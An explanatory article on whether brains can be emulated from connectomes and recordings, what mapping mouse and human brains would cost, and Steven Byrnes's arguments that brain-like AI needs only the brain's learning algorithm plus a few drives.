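A trained model can still reflect how a brain works. In 2024, Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a network to predict how a male fly moves and sings while courting a female, based on what he sees. They had filmed 459 pairs of flies, and in many of the males they had silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron. When they trained the network on one of these males, they switched off the unit that matched the silenced type, so the network had to learn what each type contributes as well as what a normal fly does. Its units' activity later had a correlation of about 0.35 with recordings from real neurons that they hadn't used in training.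 The match is far from exact, but a network that had only learned to imitate courtship would have had no particular reason to match the neurons at all.

### Models trained on recordings

Connectomes are well suited to modelling flies, because fly brains are wired similarly to one another and the wiring determines much of what flies do. Mineault notes that the function of a mammal's cortex depends more on learning. There is also no connectome of a whole mouse brain, so the most successful mouse models start from recordings.

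The best known of these models is a digital twin of the mouse's visual cortex, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), by Eric Wang and colleagues. They showed videos to several mice and recorded about 67,000 neurons for 900 minutes in total. Then they trained an artificial neural network to predict each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's behavior, such as running.

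The network has two main parts. One is shared by all the mice and captures what their visual systems have in common. The other is specific to each mouse and its neurons. To model a new mouse, the researchers could reuse the shared part, so they needed only a small amount of new data for the mouse-specific part.

The twin predicts how neurons will respond to videos the mouse has never seen. Though trained on ordinary videos, it also works for new kinds of image, such as moving dots and patterns of noise. What the twin learned about each neuron's responses also helped predict the neuron's anatomical type and which other neurons it connects to.

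The twin is very useful to researchers because they can try far more videos on it than a mouse could ever watch, then test the most interesting ones on the animal. But although it predicts the neurons' responses, it can't show how the neurons produce them, because its internal units don't correspond to particular cells. It also covers only about a thousandth of the mouse's 70 million neurons, and it doesn't learn from the videos or choose actions.

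Models have been less successful at predicting what a whole brain will do next without a video to guide them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 project that pooled recordings from 284 worms. The resulting networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to roughly two minutes would require recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. In 2025, another group trained a network on two hours of recordings from about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish. The network predicted the next moment fairly well but did worse further ahead, and training it first on two other fish didn't help.

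Finer measurements won't necessarily solve this. One of the eLife reviewers warns that adding detail doesn't guarantee insight, citing the Blue Brain Project, which tried to simulate part of a rodent's brain in great biological detail.

### How many neurons to record once the wiring is known

Combining wiring maps with recordings makes sense if the wiring leaves out too much and the recordings explain too little. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out how much recording this would take.

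Researchers used artificial networks so that they would know the right answer. One network, the "teacher", stood for the brain. They made a second network, the "student", with the same connections and connection strengths, but without the teacher's values for the properties of individual neurons, such as how easily each one becomes active. A modeller who has an excellent connectome and nothing else is in roughly the same position.

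The student often learned to produce the same overall output as the teacher while its neurons' activity differed greatly from that of the teacher's neurons. As in the lobster models, the wiring was not enough to determine the activity.

But when they also trained the student to match the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons, the student's other neurons usually matched too. The number they needed to record depended on how complicated the activity was, not on how many neurons the network contained. If the activity of a million neurons mostly follows a few dozen shared patterns, a modeller may need to record only somewhat more neurons than there are patterns. Without the connectome, matching the recorded neurons revealed little about the others.

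This result is among the most encouraging for people who hope to emulate large brains, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a human. The theory also helps identify which neurons would be most informative to record. However, the student network started with the exact strength of every connection, which electron microscopy doesn't provide, and all communication in the teacher network went through those connections.

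In 2024, Dean Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the connectome to reduce the number of experiments in which researchers activate one neuron and measure its effect on another. Only about 0.01% of the possible pairs of neurons in a fly's brain share a synapse. They argued that researchers could assume the other pairs don't directly affect each other, which would cut the number of interactions to measure about ten-thousandfold. In the worm, that assumption would have missed RID's effects on URX, ADL and AWB.

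## What it would take to map a human brain

Modellers of worm and fly brains could start from complete maps, but nobody has a complete map of any mammal's brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and mammalian neurons are also bigger and harder to trace. Even with a complete human map, modellers would have to find out what the neurons do.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

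Researchers usually preserve an animal's brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels as they kill it. With a person, they have to wait for death, and brain tissue starts to deteriorate within minutes of losing its blood supply. The largest human sample so far avoided this problem because a surgeon removed it from a living patient during an operation for epilepsy.

The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. To follow them and recognise synapses, researchers need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Before slicing the tissue, technicians stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes visible to an electron microscope. Some microscopes image a solid block of tissue instead of slices. They shave 5 to 20 nanometres off its surface with an ion beam, photograph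 the fresh surface and repeat.

Software then lines up the images and traces the neurons. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join different neurons together. Even very rare errors add up along a long axon, and some human axons run from the brain to the lower spine. One millimetre of axon passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, so software that lost track of the axon once in 50,000 images would break it about once per millimetre.

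Proofreaders do not correct all the errors. *Autoproof* (2025) calls checking everything intractable, so teams aim to assign a certain share of the synapses to identifiable neurons. A "complete" connectome therefore still contains loose fragments.

### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. The fastest microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams and capture 100 to 200 million voxels a second, after accounting for downtime. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million. The grey images show the shapes of cells very well, but show few of their molecules.

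Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of using a more powerful microscope. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies and add water, which makes the gel swell and pull the tissue's molecules apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects less than about 250 nanometres apart, but if the tissue swells 16-fold in every direction, the same microscope can distinguish objects that started about 16 nanometres apart. A whole human brain swollen that much would fill about 5,000 litres, so researchers would still have to cut it up first.

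LICONN, an expansion microscopy method from 2025, traced neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. It can also show chosen molecules in the same images. Stains marked three synaptic proteins: bassoon on the sending side, SHANK2 on the receiving side of excitatory synapses, and gephyrin on the receiving side of inhibitory ones. Another stain showed gap junctions between glial cells, which electron microscopy often misses. A different expansion method has shown more than 20 proteins in one specimen. In principle, a stain for the right receptor could distinguish a working synapse from a silent one.

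LICONN is slower than the fastest electron microscopes. The team needed 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 for a 91-beam electron microscope. But LICONN works with a standard, fairly cheap microscope, and faster light microscopes already exist.

The non-profit E11 Bio uses expansion microscopy to make proofreading easier. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes its method, PRISM, which gives neurons genes for random combinations of 18 protein tags. The tags act as a barcode, so software can match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them is damaged. The 18 tags allow 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations. In a mouse with 70 million neurons, each combination would occur in about 270 neurons even if the combinations were spread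 evenly, so the software would also have to use position and shape. E11 Bio hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations.

Getting the genes into every neuron is difficult. Researchers usually deliver them with viruses, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention a promising one that reaches 5–20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood. Only living cells can make the tags, so barcoding a human brain would mean delivering gene therapy throughout a living person's brain. Barcodes therefore look much more useful for mice than for people.

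### The maps that exist

| Tissue | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | about 300 | About ten maps of individual worms |
| Fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 166,000 | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | about 100,000 | Imaged several times, proofreading under way in 2025 |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | About 1,700 axons proofread by January 2025 |
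| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | 104 neurons proofread at release |

Two teams published maps of a fly's whole central nervous system in 2026. A group led by labs at Harvard and Princeton produced one, as Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, a map of the male fly that people soon connected to video games. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the largest brain map to date.

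The mouse sample is especially valuable because researchers recorded its activity before slicing it. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes recording about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. The team then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and found about half a billion synapses. The New York Times (2025) put the cost of the project at $100 million.

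The human sample is about one cubic millimetre, and the average human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the sample is roughly 0.00008% of a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give two different percentages: 0.00007% in their text, which is right for a slightly larger brain, and 0.000001% in a table, which is about 80 times too small. According to the Allen Institute, nobody has traced a single axon from end to end through human white matter, the nerve fibres that connect distant parts of the brain.

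The next big step is a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, including the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory. The whole mouse brain is 50 times larger, according to the grant record, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. In 2025, mouse connectome teams lost federal grants when the US government cut Harvard's funding, as The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports. Harvard promised $250 million of its own money for research affected by the cuts.

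Some public funding has continued. NIH's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* invited new proposals with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project led by Davi Bock, whose lab took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. Bock wants to make the technology available across biology rather than map a whole mouse brain.

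### How much data, and how many microscopes

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels that are 10 nanometres on each side. At two bytes per voxel, that is 2 petabytes of data. The real human sample produced 1.4 petabytes, which is close to this estimate.

Mapping a mouse brain of roughly 500 cubic millimetres would therefore take one exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes) of storage. Payne estimates that keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. A human brain, at 1.0 to 1.4 million cubic millimetres, would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or between an eighth and a sixth of one estimate of the world's total digital storage in 2025.

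Storage is probably a solvable problem. Compression software can already shrink such images up to 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the images of a human brain to about 20 exabytes. The finished wiring diagram would take up only about 460 terabytes. Researchers could save a lot of space by deleting the images after tracing the neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues would keep much of the detail in early maps in case a brain model needs it.

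Taking the pictures is harder. Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, each capturing 200 million voxels a second without a break, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in four years would take 48,000 microscopes. Forrest Collman of the Allen Institute told The New York Times that a human map "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible".

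Researchers can map a whole human brain much sooner if they accept lower resolution. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of X-ray facilities in the Asia-Pacific region, has imaged tissue at one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years. Its target resolution of 300 nanometres would show the positions of cells and the routes of long connections, but not individual synapses. The Allen Institute also plans a lower-resolution human map, limited to the larger axons, which have an insulating sheath.

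### What it would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 money, or about $5 million in total. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons cost more because they are larger and have more branches. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per mouse neuron. Multiplying these figures by the number of neurons gives a rough cost for larger maps.

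| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |

At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost more than a quarter of annual US economic output. At $1 per neuron, it would still be one of the most expensive scientific projects ever, but a group of rich countries could afford it.

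In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a detailed estimate of what it would take to map a mouse brain. Imaging it with 20 electron microscopes would take about five years and cost $200–300 million. Aligning the images and tracing the neurons by software would cost about $800 million, and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years.

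Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. That may be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading one pyramidal neuron, a large type common in the cortex, takes about 40 hours, even without following its axon to distant regions. Most mouse neurons are much smaller, so the average should be well below 40 hours, but nobody has proofread enough of them to know.

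In May 2025 Google researchers released PATHFINDER, an AI system that sped up proofreading as much as 84-fold. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, then uses a network trained on thousands of correctly traced neurons to judge whether each result has a plausible shape. If the whole gain applied to Wellcome's estimate, the 100,000 person-years would fall to about 1,200, and the $7–21 billion to between $80 million and $250 million. However, Google's team tested PATHFINDER on high-quality images of mouse cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it still has to be proven on other data.

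Even an 84-fold improvement would leave about 1.5 million person-years of proofreading for a human brain, so almost all of that work would have to be automated. Imaging would then become the main expense. Human neurons are more spread out than mouse neurons, so each one requires imaging about twice as much tissue. Scaling Wellcome's imaging cost by volume gives $480–720 billion for a human brain, or $6–8 per neuron, excluding the cost of tracing.

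Mapping neurons for $1 each therefore requires cheaper microscopy as well as automatic proofreading. Payne expects expansion microscopy to cut imaging costs to a tenth, which would bring the cost of mapping a human brain to about $50–70 billion. Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after that, assuming that AI does nearly all the proofreading. Both projections come from people who want the maps made, but the arithmetic is reasonable if the technology works.

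### Why activity is harder to record

Researchers can image a preserved brain over a long period, and if one microscope is too slow, they can buy more and divide up the slices. But they have to record brain activity while the brain is alive and whole, and to model the entire brain they would ideally record all of it at once.

The methods that record the most neurons use proteins that glow when a neuron is active, as in the worm experiments. But brain tissue scatters light, so researchers can see individual cells in a mouse brain only to a depth of about 1–1.5 millimetres. Electrodes can reach deeper and detect every spike of the neurons near them, but each one damages tissue going in and records only a small number of cells.

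Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. The worm is small and transparent, but as it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and software loses track of which neuron is which. Most such recordings also last only minutes or hours and are too slow to separate individual spikes.

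In mice, researchers have filmed about a million neurons at once, up to 20 times a second. Schons estimates that recording the whole mouse brain would require sampling all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is 700 times as much data. Most of those neurons are too deep to see, so better cameras would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues consider whole-brain recording at this level of detail physically infeasible with any technology they can foresee, except possibly "neural dust", a speculative idea for scattering tiny sensors through the brain. Even if mapping a mouse brain becomes routine, researchers may therefore never be able to record the activity of a whole one.

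The options are worse still for people. Doctors can't ethically add the glowing proteins to a healthy person's brain, so researchers mostly record with electrodes in patients who need surgery anyway. One team recorded 596 neurons from eight patients, up to about 100 at a time, for 10 to 20 minutes.

Spikes are only part of the brain's activity. Neurons also signal with neuromodulators and neuropeptides, and researchers have reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15 of the hundreds that exist.

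### Predicting function from structure

If nobody can record a whole mammalian brain, modellers will have to infer what most of its neurons do from their shapes, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the rules for this in small animals, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying them to maps of larger brains.

Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google have begun collecting the necessary data by recording activity across one larval zebrafish's brain and then scanning the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons reports that this and similar zebrafish work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The MICrONS project collected both kinds of data from a small piece of one mouse's cortex.

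Another proposal is to measure how strongly one living neuron affects another, then expand the tissue and stain the synapses between them for different receptors. Researchers could repeat this for many pairs to find the smallest set of molecules that predicts a synapse's strength. If a dozen are enough, existing expansion methods can show that many in a small sample. But Schons warns that a model might need hundreds. Each stain imaged separately adds another set of pictures, so 30 sets would increase the data for a human brain from about 2 zettabytes to at least 60, several times the world's storage in 2025.

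Rules learned from a fish or a mouse might also fail in people. In one comparison of cortex samples, neurons from macaque monkeys received a fifth to a half as many synapses as the equivalent neurons from mice. Researchers can test some rules directly on slices of human tissue removed during brain surgery, which stay alive long enough to inject current into individual neurons and measure the response. But surgeons remove tissue only where a patient's treatment requires it, so many regions would go untested, and researchers can't use a slice to learn how a neuron behaves in an intact brain.

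Modellers might not need to record every neuron to fill in what the rules miss. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that recording a small sample of neurons was often enough in artificial networks if the strength of every connection was already known. To do this for a person, researchers would ideally record and map the same brain. They would need someone willing to have electrodes implanted in many brain regions and to donate the brain after death.

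## How much of the brain must be understood to build brain-like AI

Building brain-like AI may not require a map of anyone's brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks builders can ignore nearly everything that makes copying a brain hard, because the useful part of what a brain circuit does is much simpler than how the circuit does it.

### One line of code

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes claims that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. For example, after decades of work, researchers still can't fully explain how the lobster's stomach circuit produces its rhythm, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of Python.

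The real circuit does a little more than that, since three groups of neurons have to fire in the right order. A decent replacement might still take only a page of code, even though laboratories have studied the circuit for a long time.

Byrnes also quotes a case from the book *The Idea of the Brain*. Neuroscientists have two rival models of how certain visual cells detect movement, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. Their supporters have argued for over fifty years, and even a 2017 connectome of a fly's motion-detecting circuit, with excitatory and inhibitory synapses marked, did not settle the matter. An engineer who needs a motion detector can use either model.

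Byrnes argues that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so a circuit that helps an animal should be explainable by those regularities. Byrnes accepts that this argument is much less convincing for instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in another 499. Evolution would keep it, but nobody could simply explain its purpose.

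Byrnes therefore expects human intelligence to be easier to reverse-engineer than the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm. Any detail of a worm's neurons might be a side effect, or might help in a situation that comes up once in five generations, and researchers have no good way to tell which. Researchers studying human intelligence know what they are looking for, such as the ability to hold a conversation or invent a machine.

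The comparison applies a stricter standard to the worm than to humans, as Byrnes more or less said in an added clarification. Explaining everything evolution built into a nervous system is intractable for either species, but explaining how the nervous system produces some chosen abilities is feasible. Explaining how a worm crawls towards food would still be easier than explaining how people do physics.

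### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post in Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, proposes that the learning subsystem's signals at first help the animal no more than chance would, like the output of a neural network with random weights, and become useful only as the subsystem learns.

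| | Learning subsystem | Steering subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Main parts | Cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum | Hypothalamus, brainstem |
| Share of brain volume | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| Condition at birth | Has almost everything to learn | Already working |
| Job | Model the world, predict and plan | Run reflexes and supply drives |

Genes give the learning subsystem its learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its regions, and settings such as how fast each region learns. On this view, they don't supply the learned content, which in an adult includes everything from the colour of tyres to tricks for solving equations.

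The steering subsystem contains instincts. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to a second circuit that makes them run. The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes thinks that squirrels and people have broadly similar learning algorithms, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status largely because their brainstems and hypothalamuses reward different things.

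If this is right, a builder has to find the learning algorithm and then choose some drives. Byrnes guesses that a capable machine would need only a few of the drives people have, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human language, and might need them only early in training. It could do without hunger, fear of spiders or the circuits that control vomiting, and Byrnes thinks social instincts are also unnecessary, because some sociopaths are highly intelligent.

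A machine built this way could have human-level intelligence without being very human-like. To give it human motives, engineers would have to understand the parts of the steering subsystem that produce affection, guilt and a sense of fairness. Byrnes considers this subsystem the harder half of the scheme to explain.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes in Asterisk how difficult that would be. The steering subsystem can't contain a concept such as "scientist I admire", because nobody is born with one, yet people feel ashamed when they make a mistake in front of such a person. To explain this, Byrnes proposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of circuits called Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem, such as crying or getting goosebumps, from what the learning subsystem is currently representing. This allows an innate reaction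 to become attached to a learned idea.

Marblestone thinks the theory is promising but that its details are far from validated. One piece of evidence for the division is a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if evolution built many specialised instincts into those regions and a more general learning system elsewhere. Marblestone thinks testing the rest of the theory would require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

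Galois' *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"* argues that AI researchers overrate the cortex, because several structures beneath it also support complex thought. Byrnes can accept much of this, since the learning subsystem includes the striatum and other structures outside the cortex. But if the brainstem did much of the thinking, a builder would have to understand far more of it than a few drives.

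### Is the cortex one algorithm?

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that every part of the cortex does basically the same computation, an idea called cortical uniformity. If it's true, someone who worked out one small area would be most of the way to understanding the rest, including the areas for vision, language and planning.

Some of the best evidence that different areas of the cortex are similar comes from rewiring experiments. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT reported that when they redirected fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway that normally carries sound, the auditory cortex developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The pattern was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex, so the two areas probably weren't identical to begin with, but they were similar enough for one to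 do much of what the other does.

Byrnes also argues that a patch of human cortex does a similar calculation to a patch of rat cortex, or to the equivalent tissue in a bird or lizard. If so, people are cleverer than rats largely because they have more of this tissue, with suitable connections between regions and suitable training signals.

The cortex varies from region to region, and Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. One widely used map divides it into 180 areas. Most of it has six layers of cells, but some parts have three, and the layers vary in thickness. Byrnes compares these variations to running one learning algorithm with different settings. The transitions between three-layered and six-layered cortex are gradual, and it is hard to see how one algorithm could turn gradually into an unrelated one while remaining useful at every step.

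The psychologist Gary Marcus is more sceptical. In the 2014 *Science* essay "The atoms of neural computation", Marcus, Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued that neuroscientists had spent decades looking for a single standard cortical circuit without finding one. They suggested that the cortex instead combines many different simple operations, roughly as a microprocessor combines basic instructions. If so, anyone building brain-like AI would have to discover these operations and how the brain combines them.

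The ferret results don't rule this out, because the auditory cortex might contain the same collection of operations as the visual cortex. Both views allow for a shared collection, but they differ on how many operations it contains, and nobody can count them yet.

Byrnes's argument doesn't require strict uniformity, though. Future engineers could copy the arrangement of areas from the neuroscience literature instead of working out the reason for each. They could also leave some parts out. People born without a cerebellum can live independently and hold a job, so Byrnes regards the structure as optional for AI, although it contains about 80% of the brain's neurons.

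### What fits in a genome

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes makes another argument for simplicity, that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair has four possibilities, so it takes 2 bits to record. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain.

A list of a brain's connections would take up 460 terabytes by the earlier estimate, about 600,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome can't contain such a list. Nearly all the detail in an adult's wiring must come from experience, chance, or simple rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly.

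In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to 50 megabytes, assigned half of that to the brain, and concluded that about a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. The biologist PZ Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand brain* (2010) that the brain's design isn't in the genome. Myers wrote that the genome holds "a collection of molecular tools wrapped up in bits of conditional logic". A brain results from the way those tools interact in billions of growing cells.

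Myers is right that nobody could work out the design from the DNA, but the information argument mostly holds. The molecular machinery that reads the genome was built from instructions in a genome, and biologists know of very little design information that an embryo gets from anywhere else.

A limit on information doesn't limit the length of a program. A cell doesn't need instructions for how a protein folds, because physics determines the folding. A programmer might have to write out pages of chemistry to get the same effect, or find another way to produce it. Kurzweil's million lines would be enough only in a programming language with all the relevant biology built in.

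People also disagree about how much of the genome matters. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians* includes the claim that most of the 750 megabytes is almost certainly junk, and a reply that the supposed junk finely controls when cells use their genes. Even if the reply is right, the limit is still 750 megabytes, because that figure includes every base pair. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* argues that evolution can fit a complicated design into very few bits by copying existing parts and changing them slightly, much as programmers reuse code. This explains how so little DNA can produce a complex brain, but it also means that a short genome doesn't guarantee a design people would find simple.

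The human genome's 750 megabytes would hold nearly 19 million lines of code at 40 characters a line, which is a lot to understand. The worm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, almost as many as a person, so the number of genes is a poor guide to an animal's intelligence. The size of the genome is good evidence that brains must learn most of what they know, but only weakly suggests that people can easily work out how brains learn it.

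Byrnes has a better argument for simplicity, which is that human brains invented quantum mechanics. Nothing like it existed on the African savannah, so evolution can't have built in special machinery for it. The learning algorithm must therefore rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of smaller things. Byrnes can't see how an algorithm based on such assumptions could be horrendously complicated. But applying even a few assumptions efficiently might take many methods, as it does in a modern chess program.

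### How much evolution built in

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, draws a different lesson from the same mismatch between genome and brain. In a 2019 paper, *A critique of pure learning*, Zador called this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck". Because the genome can't specify every connection, evolution has to produce compact rules for growing useful circuits. Zador thinks these rules contain a great deal of knowledge about how to behave.

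In lecture slides, Zador writes that "the brain comes mostly prepackaged". Many animals can do impressive things soon after birth, and laboratory trainers usually have to build on what an animal does naturally. People spend far longer learning than other animals, but Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory quotes Zador as saying that circuits "primed and ready" for language help them learn it.

In 2024, Zador and colleagues tested such packaging in artificial networks. They trained a small network, representing the genome, to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. The larger network could then recognise handwritten digits quite well before any training of its own. This shows that a short description can hold a useful skill, but not that the cortex gets its skills this way.

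Byrnes agrees that animals have many innate abilities but places nearly all of them in the steering subsystem. He criticizes Zador's 2019 paper for treating the brain as a single thing, without considering that the cortex might learn from scratch while the brainstem doesn't. In a 2023 review that supports Byrnes on this, Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements, but gradually begins to over the first year and beyond.

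Older babies' behavior is harder to interpret because they have had plenty of time to learn. A three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds. Even with newborns, researchers have argued for decades about whether they imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies also do this in response to flashing lights and bursts of music.

A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a harder case. If experimenters keep an animal's eyelids closed from birth, neurons in its visual cortex still respond to lines at particular angles when first recorded. The animal can't have learned this by looking at lines. Byrnes had suggested that waves of spontaneous activity in the retina might serve as training data before the eyes open. Such waves exist, but if evolution shaped them to train the cortex to detect edges, then knowledge of edges was still built in, though indirectly.

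The human face area raises the same question. Zador's slides cite studies of this patch of cortex, which responds strongly to faces and is in roughly the same place in everyone. In one of these studies, from 2020, the corresponding patch responded when people blind from birth explored faces by touch. They could not have developed it by looking at faces. Large-scale wiring may determine where the patch forms, as Byrnes's theory allows, but a builder who left out that wiring might lose something useful.

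Byrnes also gives evidence that the genome can't specify every circuit in advance. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many ways. Storing even one bit for each would take over 6 gigabytes, eight times the size of the genome. In fruit flies, similar cells connect differently even in genetically identical animals. If such connections are random at small scales, the cells that receive their signals have to learn what those signals mean.

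The argument is strongest for the cerebellum and its equivalent in flies. The commenter pointed out that connections between layers of the visual cortex are far from random and that nearby cells tend to respond to similar things.

For an engineer, this dispute is partly about speed. Byrnes and the commenter nearly agreed that a program could start without the cortex's evolved shortcuts and eventually learn to do the same things, though the commenter thought it might take longer. Large language models have learned grammar without innate language circuits, but from far more words than any child hears. The shortcuts matter more if the builder wants a machine to learn as quickly as a person.

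### The algorithm nobody has found

If the cortex runs a fairly simple algorithm, it is odd that nobody has identified it. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Dozens of theories try to explain what the layers do, and they contradict one another. Some have working simulations, which Byrnes calls "unimpressive toy models". A correct and complete theory should let someone write a program that can see, talk and reason.

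Byrnes replies that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to find. People put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late, and statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a clear framework.

The long search also points to a gap in the thesis. A programmer can replace the lobster's circuit because its job is obvious. The cortex learns, predicts and plans, but that description is too vague to program from. Working out the cortex's input and output in enough detail to write the code may be most of the difficulty, and the lobster's one-line rhythm is no evidence that this will be easy.

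A simple core can also take a lot of development. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a 30-page guide could convey the main ideas behind modern language models, yet it took many years of research to get from those ideas to today's systems. The commenter also thought the brain looked far more complex than a language model. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to improve much faster once it starts to work, partly because engineers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

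Byrnes's estimates are deliberately loose. In the post on learning from scratch, Byrnes says people might understand the learning subsystem well enough in 20 years, or it might take 5 years or 100. *Foom & Doom 1* gives "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025 for superintelligence of this kind. In the earlier post on brain-inspired AI, Byrnes guessed a few decades and admitted that this was "very much not a common view".

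Many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries. Byrnes thinks they usually mean a bigger task than building brain-like AI requires: finding every calculation in the brain and how neurons carry it out. He agrees that this could well take centuries. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as finishing. But this can't explain all of it, because the smaller task also includes finding the learning algorithm, which neuroscientists have been looking for since Mountcastle's time.

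### Who is trying to build it

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience, has pursued Mountcastle's idea longer than almost anyone. Hawkins theorizes that each column of cortex learns its own complete models of objects, storing what it senses along with its location on the object, and that the columns then vote on what the object is. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Hawkins's company Numenta, is turning the theory into open-source software called Monty.

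Monty moves a simulated sensor over an object, as a person might explore a mug with a fingertip. In tests published in 2025, it learned 77 household objects and could recognise them at new angles. It could also learn new objects one at a time without forgetting the old ones, which is difficult for ordinary neural networks. These are real advantages, but Monty would need far more than object recognition to invent something new.

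Dileep George, who co-founded Numenta with Hawkins, later started the company Vicarious. In 2017 its researchers described a vision system, partly modelled on the visual cortex, that could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots. It needed far fewer training examples than the neural networks of the time. In 2025 George and colleagues published a theory that assigns each step of that system's calculation to particular layers of the cortex and to the thalamus. This is the kind of account Byrnes says is missing, although so far it covers only vision and is one of several competing theories.

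Other projects borrow broader principles. In 2025 the company Verses, whose chief scientist was the neuroscientist Karl Friston, announced AXIOM, a program based on his theory that brains act to reduce uncertainty about the world. AXIOM learned ten simple video games within 10,000 steps each. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to found a company, has proposed a design closer to Byrnes's division. It would learn a model of the world and use it to plan, while a fixed module supplied its basic drives.

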